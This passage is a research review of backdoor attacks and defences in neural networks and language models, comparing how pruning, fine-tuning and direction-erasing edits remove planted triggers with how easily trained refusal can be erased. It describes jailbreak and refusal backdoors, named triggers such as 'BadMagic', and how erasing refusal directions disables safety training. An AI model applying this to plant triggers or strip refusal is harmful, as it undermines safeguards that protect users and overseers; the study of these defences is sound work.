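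"Fine-Pruning" tested pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean inputs first, on three backdoors. A pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify anyone as a chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech network mishear spoken digits, and a Post-it note made a network misread traffic signs. Pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. These drops came only after 68–82% of the pruned layer's neurons had been removed, because many of the first neurons to go were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs.

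Liu and colleagues then designed an attack on their own defence. They removed the idle neurons first, trained the backdoor into the neurons that handled clean inputs, and put the idle ones back as decoys. Pruning the new face network reduced ASR only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of 4.

Their final method, fine-pruning, follows pruning with clean fine-tuning. The table gives ASR in per cent.

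| Network | Where the backdoor sits | No defence | Clean fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Idle neurons | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | Idle neurons | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech | Shared neurons | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Idle neurons | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

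Liu and colleagues explain the results by which neurons each step affects. Clean data does not activate idle neurons, so their gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning barely changes them, but pruning removes them. A backdoor in shared neurons survives pruning, but fine-tuning changes the weights it depends on. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning lowered ASR only from 99% to 92% for the backdoor in idle neurons, but from 90% to 42% for the one in shared neurons. The speech results don't fit, because fine-tuning removed slightly less of the backdoor in shared neurons than of the one in idle neurons.

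### Looking for sensitive neurons instead

Idleness is a crude sign of a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a better one. They multiplied each neuron's weights w and bias b (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) by factors close to 1, and searched for the factors that did the most damage on clean images:

maximise loss((1 + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

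Backdoored networks failed under smaller changes than clean networks did. When they misclassified an image, they usually gave it the backdoor's target label, even though none of the images contained the trigger. The search had activated the backdoor by changing the network itself.

To find the neurons responsible, Wu and Wang gave each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and minimised

α · loss(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max loss((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

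The part weighted by α preserves accuracy on clean images, and the other part lowers the masks of neurons that do damage when disturbed. The method then removes the neurons with the lowest masks, without fine-tuning.

With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang's pruning method reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the other, while lowering accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left success rates of 0.3% to 65% on the same attacks. Against an attack that blends random noise into the image, Wu and Wang removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or about 5%.

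The method can fail if the search for damaging factors is too aggressive. In that same network, pruning after a more thorough search removed 296 neurons but left an ASR of 31%, because too many neurons looked suspicious. A smaller type of network needed a lower limit on the factors, and its accuracy fell sharply once it lost more than 5% of its neurons. A backdoor may therefore be difficult to separate from the rest of a network even if it occupies only a small part.

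### Smoothing out or provoking the backdoor

Cruder pruning has worked poorly on language models. *CROW* (Min, Pham et al., 2024) tested a version that removes the smallest weights. Against backdoors that made a model refuse ordinary requests, it lowered the average ASR from 92% to 63% in Llama-2-7B and from 90% to 67% in Llama-2-13B. It had little effect on a backdoor that made CodeLlama-13B insert a line of code into its programs, where the ASR stayed above 72%. More selective pruning might still work, since the smallest weights may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

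CROW leaves every part in place and uses fine-tuning to smooth out unusual internal changes. Min and colleagues noticed that a clean model's activations change gradually from layer to layer, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored model. They measure this as

inconsistency = average of (1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))) over all layers and tokens

where h_l is the activation after layer l, and cos is the cosine similarity. CROW is meant for defenders who don't know the trigger. It therefore disturbs each clean input slightly in the way that raises inconsistency most, as a stand-in for the trigger, and then trains the model to minimise

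loss on clean text + α · inconsistency under the disturbance

The idea is that a trigger begins as a small change in the input and grows as it passes through the network. In a hypothetical example, a change that grows by 20% per layer is about 340 times larger after 32 layers, while one that grows by 1% is only about 1.4 times larger. Keeping each layer's output close to its input should therefore stop the trigger from growing enough to change the response.

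With 100 clean examples, CROW reduced the average attack success rate of the planted refusals to 5% in Llama-2-7B and 7% in Llama-2-13B. Min and colleagues caution that α needs careful tuning. On a code model, doubling it from their usual setting removed the backdoor completely but lowered a helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10. They did not test attackers who train a backdoor to keep its internal changes smooth.

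*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds on a different regularity: in six backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A defender can therefore look for a shift in the activations instead of searching through possible trigger words. BEEAR alternates between finding one shift that brings out unwanted behaviour on many prompts and training the model to behave safely despite that shift. The training includes ordinary examples to keep the model useful.

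The trigger switched off refusal in seven of the eight models tested. Removing the backdoor lowered the attack success rate in these models from 76–95% to 0–7.5%. The eighth model wrote vulnerable code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the removal and in none afterwards. A comparison method that searched for trigger words worked about as well when given the trigger's length and position, but left an attack success rate of 72% when it searched in the wrong position.

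BEEAR needs a description of the unwanted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may miss a backdoor with a narrower purpose than the defender has in mind, such as inserting particular web addresses. The results are also little evidence of how easily refusal can be removed from a model, because removing these seven backdoors and strengthening refusal were the same task.

### Removing one direction and protecting four others

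BEEAR's observation suggests a more direct approach. If a trigger always moves the activations in the same direction, a defender could edit the weights to stop the model from writing along that direction. Kim, Lampos and Drayson tested such an edit, NEEDLE, in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (September 2026). It requires no fine-tuning, but the defender must already know the trigger, perhaps from a scanner like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built.

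The backdoor direction in each layer is the model's average activations during triggered responses minus its average during ordinary ones, with the part that lies along the ordinary average removed. Translated into words, the direction for a backdoor that produced insults gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the direction for one that inserted a secret key into code gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Fragments of the trigger, such as "MAGIC", also appeared, so the directions seem to mix recognition of the trigger with the response to it.

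They also estimate four directions for refusal. One is the average difference between refusing and complying with harmful requests, and the other three capture the main ways individual cases differ from that average. The refusal subspace consists of all combinations of these four directions. The table shows how much the backdoor direction overlaps with this subspace, from 0 (at right angles to it) to 1 (entirely inside it).

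| What the backdoor does | Gemma-3-4B, average refusal direction | Gemma-3-4B, all four | Qwen3-4B, average refusal direction | Qwen3-4B, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Inserts a secret key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

In models of this size, a random direction would overlap with the subspace by only about 0.04. A planted refusal overlaps with trained refusal, as expected, but even the insults overlap with it substantially, perhaps because insulting and refusing both replace a helpful answer. Looking only at the average refusal direction would miss most of that overlap.

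Plain weight orthogonalisation would remove the backdoor direction b and take some of the refusal signal with it. NEEDLE instead changes the weights only along u, the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace:

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / |u|², where u = b − RRᵀb

W is the weight matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream, and the columns of R are the four refusal directions.

A two-dimensional example with one refusal direction shows the difference. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), r = (1, 0), and let one column of W be w = (1, 1). The component of w along b is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Plain removal subtracts 1.4b and leaves

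(1, 1) − (0.84, 1.12) = (0.16, −0.12)

The component along b is now zero, but the component along r has dropped from 1 to 0.16. For the protected edit, u = b − 0.6r = (0, 0.8) and |u|² = 0.64, so the result is

(1, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 1.4 / 0.64 = (1, −0.75)

This also has no component along b, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1.

The protected edit has to change the weights more than plain removal does, and it moved the column by 1.75 rather than 1.4. In general, an overlap of c makes the change 1/√(1 − c²) times as large, which is 1.02 times at an overlap of 0.19 and almost 2 times at 0.86. If the backdoor direction lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and no protected edit would exist.

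Editing one layer changes the input to later layers. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the layers in order and add a small correction to each that brings the refusal signal back towards its original value.

### How well the protected edit works

The experiments covered three target behaviours with two triggers each, in both models. The table gives averages over the six backdoors, with Gemma's figure first and Qwen's second. Utility is the relative change in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The last column shows the change in the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

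| Method | ASR (%) | Utility (%) | Harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 / 99.1 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 / 5.0 | −0.5 / −0.7 | +4.0 / −3.7 |
| On-trigger training | 29.4 / 29.6 | +0.7 / +1.9 | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 / 65.4 | +0.8 / +2.0 | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 / 63.3 | −14.8 / −4.5 | +19.8 / +3.6 |

NEEDLE also changed the models' responses to ordinary prompts far less than the other methods did. CROW did much worse in Kim and colleagues' tests than in Min and colleagues' tests. Tuning, which Min and colleagues had warned about, may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues used recommended settings on newer models.

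The weak result for on-trigger training is misleading because it comes entirely from the code backdoors, which activated only when a prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code. The training added the trigger to general requests, which mostly did not activate these backdoors, and left an ASR of 84–92%. NEEDLE used coding requests to find its direction and reduced ASR to zero. On the other eight backdoors, on-trigger training left an ASR of at most 1%, while NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. On-trigger training therefore removes a backdoor more thoroughly than NEEDLE when its examples match the real trigger.

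NEEDLE's advantage over on-trigger training is that it damages refusal less. Among the models with a planted refusal, on-trigger training raised the share of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. Planted refusals were also the hardest backdoors for NEEDLE to remove, because an edit that protects refusal also protects much of a backdoor that consists of refusing. In Qwen, where the overlap was greatest, attack success rates of 11.5% and 15.5% remained.

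The apparent safety gain in Qwen comes from a single model, in which harmful answers fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five, they rose by 1.2 points on average. Some models were also unsafe before the edit. Gemma with an insult backdoor answered 48% or 64% of harmful requests harmfully, depending on the trigger, compared with 4–7% for Gemma with a planted refusal. This is probably because the insult training data contained no refusals of harmful requests, while the planted-refusal data did. NEEDLE can preserve only the refusal that remains after someone has planted the backdoor.

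Kim and colleagues also used one of the insult backdoors in Gemma to test how much each part of the method contributes. Removing the backdoor direction without protection raised harmful answers by 14 points. Protecting the average refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, protecting all four reduced it to 6.7, and the correction reduced it to 5.8. Unprotected removal lowered utility by only 0.3%, so a defender who ran only the usual capability tests would have missed the damage to refusal.

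The edit also cut the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoor in a 12-billion-weight Gemma model from 100% to 0.5%. For two backdoors planted by training all the weights, it cut ASR to 5% and 2%. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later training brings the backdoor behaviour back.

Backdoor removal does not always work this well. In *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, Hernandez (2024) planted backdoors in GPT-2, a small early language model, and tried to block them with a filter at one point in the network. The filters were trained only on clean text, with no information about the trigger. They removed a backdoor completely in roughly 10% of cases and partly in about 60%, often leaving the first few words of the planted text. Hernandez suggests that the model may store or carry the backdoor in several places. However, NEEDLE uses the trigger and edits many layers, so the difference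 in results may come more from the methods than from the backdoors.

### How concentrated is refusal?

Refusal also seems to depend on a small share of the weights. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) report in *Localizing Safety Alignment* that *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) separated the weights that matter for safety from those that matter for general ability. The safety-critical part was about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks (the independent components of the weight matrices). This is close to the 5% of neurons that Wu and Wang removed from an image model, although weights and neurons are not directly comparable.

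Zong and colleagues tried adding refusal instead of removing it. They copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and counted the resulting refusals. Each test used 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

| Model pair | Weights copied | Refusals out of 30 in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Feed-forward | 19, 17, 27 |
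| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attention | 5, 2, 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Feed-forward | 21, 4, 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 5, 0, 0 |

Copying the feed-forward weights restored far more of the refusal behaviour than copying the attention weights, though neither restored every refusal. These models have several times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so part of the difference may come from copying more of the network. In the DeepSeek pair, copying the feed-forward weights also led to over-refusal, with the model declining 11 of 30 harmless requests.

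Within the feed-forward weights, one group of neighbouring layers restored the most refusals in all six searches by Zong and colleagues. But in five of them, copying further groups sometimes reduced the number of refusals, and a selected subset could restore more refusals than the full set. The effect of changing one part of the refusal mechanism therefore depends on the state of the others. An experiment that adds refusal to a model also can't show how much refusal would remain if someone removed the same part from a model that already had it.

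Kim and colleagues' data give a more direct indication. To check that their four directions influence refusal, they took requests that the models had refused and erased the directions from the activations at one point in the network. The table shows the resulting refusal rates.

| What they erased | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 96 |
| The average refusal direction | 48 | 70 |
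| The other three directions | 27 | 59 |
| All four | 18 | 44 |
| Random directions, to the same extent as all four | 56–81 | 73–81 |

Together, the three extra directions affected refusal more than the average one did, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' evidence for several refusal directions. The random changes also noticeably reduced refusal, so part of the loss came from general disturbance of the weights.

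Refusal is still vulnerable to edits. Kim and colleagues intervened at only one point in the network, but erasing a single direction throughout it, as Arditi and colleagues did, stops most refusals with few side effects, so an adversary can expect to keep most of the model's utility.

### Does safety in pretraining help?

The models in these experiments learned to refuse late in training, and a behaviour added late might be easier to separate from the rest. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tests whether building safety in from the start makes refusal harder to remove. "Abliteration" is a common name for erasing refusal directions. The study covers 20 systems, including checkpoints of the small open model SmolLM2-1.7B that differ in their pretraining data. One was trained on unfiltered data and another only on text that classifiers rated as safe. Others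 added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags marking harmful material, and dialogues containing refusals, and the final one combined everything.

The study tests each system on 100 harmful and harmless prompts before and after the edit, and several judges classify the responses as refusals or non-refusals. Comparing the checkpoints can separate the effect of teaching a model to refuse from the effect of changing what it learns about harmful subjects. The research on directions suggests that the edit should weaken the effect of the refusal dialogues most, since they train the response it targets. It should weaken the effect of filtering less, because erasing a direction can't restore knowledge that the model never acquired.

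Counting refusals could hide this advantage. After the edit, a model with filtered pretraining might stop refusing but give a useless answer, which would count as a lost refusal even though the protection had held. Developers releasing open-weight models need to know how much harmful help an edited model gives, as well as how often it refuses.

### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

Erasing a direction carries over best from backdoors to refusal. It stops most refusals and nearly eliminates backdoors with several different targets. Both behaviours also depend heavily on a small share of the network. The evidence for pruning is less complete, because the selective method that worked so well on backdoors was developed on image models, and the language-model tests used a much cruder version. CROW gives little basis for predictions about refusal, because it relies on the abrupt internal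 changes that a planted trigger causes, and nobody has shown that an ordinary harmful request causes them too.

Refusal's multiple routes make it harder to remove completely than a typical backdoor, but an adversary doesn't need complete removal. A defender who removes a backdoor wants to keep the model's refusals, so the overlap that Kim and colleagues found between the two is a real problem. An adversary who removes refusals cares only about utility, so shared mechanisms would deter them only if those mechanisms also supported abilities they wanted to use.

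In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues moved a backdoor into neurons that the speech network needed for its ordinary work, so pruning the backdoor lowered accuracy by 55 points. A developer might similarly try to tie refusal to useful abilities, so that removing it would damage them too. The risk is that ordinary fine-tuning would then change the weights that refusal depends on, as it did with the traffic-sign backdoor.

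Refusal in current models seems to share enough with ordinary behaviour for fine-tuning to disturb it, but not enough for its removal to do much damage to the model's utility. Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning can destroy refusal, which would be unlikely if refusal depended on parts of the model that stay idle in ordinary use. Erasing refusal usually reduces utility only slightly, though the loss should be large if refusal depended on parts the model can't do without.

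## What happens when refusal itself is planted as a backdoor?

Some researchers have planted backdoors that make a model refuse when a trigger appears. These backdoors come closer to a direct test of refusal training's durability than the comparisons so far, because they teach the same kind of response and the main difference is the trigger. Some are attacks that make a model useless by having it decline ordinary requests. Others are defenses that a company plants to protect the model's refusal of harmful requests.

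### Refusals planted as attacks

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat that were meant to make it give one specific refusal message. They used five kinds of trigger, including the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". They also used the same triggers to plant jailbreak backdoors, which make the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, under six defences.

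| Defence | What it changes | Planted refusals | Jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Clean fine-tuning | Weights | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | Weights | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Pruning | Weights | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| CROW | Weights | 4.7 | 85.6 |
| Adjusting how randomly the model picks words | Output | 18.1 | 83.6 |
| CleanGen | Output | 0.1 | 42.2 |

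The starting figure for jailbreaks comes from the benchmark's main results. The benchmark's defence results give a starting average of 96.1% instead, but the five numbers behind that average are identical to those for a different task, so they are probably a copying error. The paper also reports that some defences raised the jailbreak rate, which is consistent only with the lower figure from the main results.

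CleanGen's result was 0.09% before rounding, but the backdoor would still work if someone ran the model without CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged. Among the defences that change the weights, CROW did best. Pruning also worked fairly well, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns partly to the fixed response used in the refusal backdoor. A planted refusal ties the trigger to one sentence, which gives a defence a stable link to overwrite, whereas a jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer to each harmful request. They add that fine-tuning may strengthen a jailbreak backdoor by weakening the model's safety training.

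The second reason may explain more. Clean fine-tuning teaches the model to answer helpfully, which is the behaviour needed to repair a planted refusal. Repairing a jailbreak backdoor requires the model to refuse harmful requests again, and ordinary fine-tuning often weakens that behaviour. Zeng and colleagues trained directly for safe responses and largely removed seven jailbreak backdoors, so varied responses don't make a backdoor hard to remove if the defence trains the behaviour that the backdoor suppresses.

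Clean fine-tuning worked unevenly on the planted refusals. It cut ASR from 99% to 11% when the trigger was "Discussing OpenAI" and from 55% to 9% when it was "Current year: 2024", but only from 95% to 70% when it was "BadMagic". The model and the kind of response were the same each time, so neither can explain the difference. The phrases in ordinary English lost far more of their effect than the nonsense word, as one would expect if ordinary training interferes most with triggers that resemble ordinary text. Position may also matter, since the phrases always came at the start of the prompt and the nonsense word could appear anywhere. If the wording is the reason, this suggests that fine-tuning would weaken trained refusal easily too, because its triggers are mostly requests in ordinary language.

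### Are planted refusals harder to suppress?

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It describes refusal backdoors as more resistant than others, probably because they share mechanisms with the model's legitimate safety behaviour.

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored copies of a model on the same triggered prompts and find the features that changed most. They did this for three backdoors: a jailbreak, a lock that opened with a password, and one that made the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features recurred in at least two of the three. The researchers then tested whether these features also controlled backdoors not used in the search, including a planted refusal, by suppressing each feature when the trigger was present and amplifying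 it when the trigger was absent.

The table shows the strongest effect of any single feature in Qwen3-8B. The first column is the reduction in ASR, and the second is how often the target behaviour appeared without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Suppressing a feature (%) | Amplifying a feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 98 | 72 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 | 98 |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 100 | 39 |
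| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 81 | 78 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96 | 91 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42 | 30 |

Suppressing one feature stopped the planted refusals completely. A cruder method, which used a single direction taken from another backdoor, still reduced them by 77%, nearly as much as it reduced jailbreaks. These results don't support the claim that planted refusals resist this kind of intervention. The refusals were no harder to switch off than the other planted behaviors, although they were harder to switch on than most of them.

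The better evidence for the claim comes from Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which blocks the shared features while someone trains on the backdoor data. In Qwen3-8B, CAFT reduced the jailbreak's ASR from 95% to 3% and the "watching" backdoor's from 100% to zero, but Mahmoud and colleagues report that refusals were harder to suppress this way. However, CAFT tests whether a defender can stop a backdoor from forming, not whether anyone can remove it afterwards. A planted refusal may form despite the block because the model can already refuse, so the attacker only has to connect the trigger to that ability. This explanation is plausible because Kim and colleagues measured a large overlap between planted and trained refusal when testing NEEDLE.

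The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Li and colleagues compared planted refusals with jailbreaks in a chat model released in 2023, and applied their defences after planting. Mahmoud and colleagues used newer models from three families, compared refusals with a wider range of backdoors, and found the resistance mainly when they intervened during planting. The two results could both be right, because a behaviour that is hard to keep out of a model can still be easy to remove later.

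### When the model refuses in other words

The studies also count refusals differently. Mahmoud and colleagues counted any explicit refusal, while *BackdoorLLM* defines the target as a specific message, so it could have counted a backdoor as removed when the model was still refusing in different words.

*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Disabling attention heads involved in the backdoor cut Llama's use of that exact wording from nearly 100% of triggered responses to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the time, often beginning "We are sorry" instead.

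The author also tried subtracting a backdoor direction from the activations. Judged by the exact sentence, this removed 95% of the backdoor in Llama and 75% in Qwen. The author then measured how many good answers had come back, using

remaining effect = 1 − (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected without the trigger)

In Llama, 30.5% of responses to triggered prompts were good after the intervention, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the intervention removed only 46% of the backdoor. In Qwen, it removed 28%. A language model graded the responses and was about as accurate as the author on a sample of 280.

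The exact wording was evidently easier to disrupt than the tendency to refuse. That fits the idea that the trigger had connected to the model's general ability to refuse. But many of the new refusals were near copies of the planted sentence, so the interventions may only have disturbed its first few words. Either way, counting only the original sentence would make planted refusals look easier to remove than they are. Refusal training teaches many wordings from the start, so blocking one of them should have even less effect on a trained refusal.

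Refusals without the trigger can also distort the results. Some training sets teach a model to refuse more generally than intended. The ASR then includes refusals unrelated to the trigger, so a defence aimed at the trigger can't fully lower it. This hardly affected *BackdoorLLM*, where the models refused at most 3.5% of ordinary prompts without a trigger. In the replication, however, disabling attention heads made both models start refusing some ordinary requests, so trying to remove the backdoor can itself make a model refuse more widely.

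### A secret prompt that protects refusal

In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor trigger to protect a model's refusals. The method is for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies the training data and can undermine the model's refusals by including harmful examples. The company runs the training and the finished model, to which the customer later sends requests.

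The company first generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. It then prepares 11 safety examples, each pairing a harmful question from a different policy category with a safe answer, and puts the secret prompt at the start of each. It adds these examples to the customer's data and trains the model to minimise

Σ loss(customer's answer, given the customer's prompt) + Σ loss(safe answer, given the secret prompt and a harmful question)

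When the model is in use, the company adds the secret prompt to every request. The customer's harmful examples never contain it, so the model can learn to answer harmful questions when the prompt is absent and refuse them when it is present.

The original Llama-2-7B-Chat model failed to refuse 3.3% of harmful requests. After training on harmful examples with no defence, it failed to refuse 94.9%. The table shows the failure rate with the 11 safety examples added, depending on whether the secret prompt was present in training and in use.

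| Safety examples in training | Secret prompt added in use (%) | No secret prompt in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the secret prompt | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| With the secret prompt | 3.6 | 26.2 |

The secret prompt did almost nothing unless the model had trained with it, so the effect was learned. But most of the improvement didn't need the prompt. Training on the same safety examples without it cut the failure rate from 95% to 35%. The model that had trained with the prompt had a failure rate of 26% when the prompt was missing and 4% when it was present. This is the same confound as before, on a larger scale. The prompt accounts for the drop from 26% to 4%, and the rest is ordinary refusal that came back with a little retraining.

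The method worked less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it lowered the failure rate from 75.6% to 14.9%, though 11 ordinary safety examples lowered it only to 60.0%. Wang and colleagues also tested more realistic data that mixed harmful examples with examples of a useful task. When the task was summarising dialogues, the failure rate fell from 72.0% to 10.6%, and the summaries became slightly worse.

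The model also kept answering harmless questions, even though the secret prompt was present whenever the model was in use and none of the 11 safety examples paired it with a harmless question. So the model had not simply learned to refuse whenever it saw the prompt. Most likely, it could still recognise harmful requests, and the secret prompt restored the connection between recognising them and refusing.

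### Why the method doesn't protect released weights

The defence depends on the company controlling both training and use. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the secret prompt and fine-tune the model further without adding any safety examples. If the company keeps the prompt secret, nobody outside can apply the protection. Publishing the prompt would let honest users use the protection, but would also let attackers train against it with the prompt present.

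In a malicious backdoor, the attacker wants the target behaviour and supplies the trigger to get it. With a protective trigger, the company wants the refusal, so the company has to supply the trigger. Once an adversary runs the model, the company can no longer do this, and the adversary has no reason to.

Ordinary refusal does not have this weakness. Its trigger is the harmful request, so an adversary who wants harmful help has to set it off by asking in some form. Refusal can therefore still work in a downloaded model, at least until someone changes the weights. However, the trigger is broad and public, which makes refusal easy to target.

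### How long do protective triggers last?

In *Backdoor4Good* (March 2026), Li and colleagues planted a safety trigger in the system prompt of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All four gave the intended refusal every time the trigger was present and at most 2% of the time when it was absent. Ten to twenty examples with the trigger were enough to plant this behavior in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

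That second figure is worrying for a safeguard, but *Backdoor4Good* treats it as a success because it counts a refusal without the trigger as leakage. In its example, the model without the trigger complies with a request for an app to help drivers evade speed cameras. If the other test requests were similarly harmful, the training made refusal depend on a narrow trigger instead of a broad one and left the model less safe whenever the system prompt was missing. Wang and colleagues' model leaked much more, so it would be safer than this one if its developers lost control of it.

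When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models further, the planted behaviours often survived training on general instructions but weakened more under training on code. In some models the safety trigger was more sensitive than the others. This fits the suggestion in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* that a conditional behaviour survives better when the new data resembles the data that installed it. The later training was ordinary and did not target the trigger, so the experiment measures only persistence, although Li and colleagues describe the result as tamper resistance. They also note that protection weakens when new training data contains strong or competing system instructions.

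Li and Kim (2026) rebuilt Wang and colleagues' defence as SafeTrigger in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Further training on one general instruction dataset raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model from 5.5% to 8.0%, and training on another raised it to 7.3%. Li and Kim call this relatively strong persistence in the paper, partly because the developer can plant the trigger again whenever it retrains the model, but their conference slides rate it as only moderate. Planting the trigger again is maintenance, which a developer can't do for copies that other people have already downloaded.

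### Positive backdoor or secret alignment?

Researchers disagree about whether such triggers should count as safeguards. *Backdoor4Good* defends them by arguing that intent and oversight determine whether a backdoor is harmful. A planted trigger can be easy to install and more predictable than ordinary refusal training, and its owner can check whether it works.

Li and Kim want researchers to stop using the term "positive backdoor" because it implies that good intentions make the mechanism safe. They propose the neutral term "secret alignment" and argue that nobody should assume such a mechanism is secure until it passes tests on six criteria. The table applies these criteria to their version of SafeTrigger.

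| Criterion | What it asks | Result for SafeTrigger |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the trigger reliably produce the behaviour? | 5.5% of harmful requests get past the model |
| Harmlessness | Does the model keep its normal abilities? | Accuracy on a mathematics test falls from 24.0% to 18.4% |
| Persistence | Does the behaviour survive later updates? | 7.3–8.0% of harmful requests get past after further training |
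| Efficiency | How much data and computing does it need? | About ten examples, under 1% of the training data |
| Robustness | Does it withstand unusual inputs and deliberate attempts to override it? | 18.8% get past after a customer trains in a competing trigger |
| Reliability | Does it cause or leave problems in real use? | It does not address hostile prompts, so the model keeps its existing weaknesses |

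The robustness result damages a security claim most, because the customer did not need to find the secret prompt. The mathematics result also qualifies Wang and colleagues' finding that the defence preserves utility. Wang and colleagues had not used that test, and SafeTrigger's scores fell only slightly on the three tests that both teams used.

Li and Kim reply to three objections. The first is that using backdoors for defence legitimises an attack. They answer that a neutral name makes the mechanism easier to examine. The second is that cryptography and access controls offer stronger guarantees. They reply that developers may still choose triggers because triggers need few resources, and that these developers should then have to prove what they promise. The third is that good benchmark results are sufficient. They point out that a mechanism can pass a narrow test and then fail after more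 training or under attack.

The criteria are useful whatever the triggers are called. *Backdoor4Good* acknowledges that its triggers work best when their owner controls the system prompt, so the two sides differ more in emphasis than on the facts. They mainly disagree about what the default should be. The label "positive" obscures how much a trigger's value depends on what other protections exist. An easily added trigger that usually works may be worth having for a company with other protections, but it would be close to useless as the only safeguard in an open-weight model.

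Choosing a trigger also involves a trade-off between openness and secrecy. *Backdoor4Good* favours meaningful triggers that people can audit. But Wang and colleagues warn that customers might guess a meaningful prompt and train against it. They also found that meaningful prompts worked slightly less well, with failure rates of 7.3% and 7.6%, compared with 3.6% for random tokens.

### A planted refusal with a broader trigger

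SudoLM, another method Li and Kim tested, is closer to ordinary refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer general questions normally but refuse medical questions unless the prompt contained a secret key. The key is a narrow trigger, but the refusal depends on the model recognising a whole subject, however the question is worded.

They report accuracy, precision and recall, and these can be turned into a refusal rate. Recall is the share of permitted questions that the model answered. Precision is the share of its answers that went to permitted questions. In their data, permitted questions outnumbered medical questions without the key by three to one, so

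share of forbidden questions answered = 3 × recall × (1 / precision − 1)

Before further training, recall was 0.908 and precision 0.999, so the model answered about 0.3% of the forbidden questions. After training on the first general instruction dataset, the figures were 0.904 and 0.761, which gives

3 × 0.904 × (1 / 0.761 − 1) ≈ 0.85

The refusal rate had therefore fallen from nearly 100% to about 15%. After training on the second dataset, it was about 65%. The reported accuracy is consistent with these estimates.

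These were the same two datasets that raised SafeTrigger's failure rate by no more than three points. They also left intact an ownership watermark that responded to secret phrases with one fixed word. Li and Kim attribute such differences to how many different responses a trigger has to control and how much the model has to judge before responding. The watermark controls a single memorised word and requires little judgement, while SudoLM has to classify the subject and then check for the key. If this explanation is right, ordinary refusal should also be relatively fragile, because it requires a judgement about harm and covers many different responses. But Li and Kim based the explanation on the same three methods that it explains, so it still needs an independent test.

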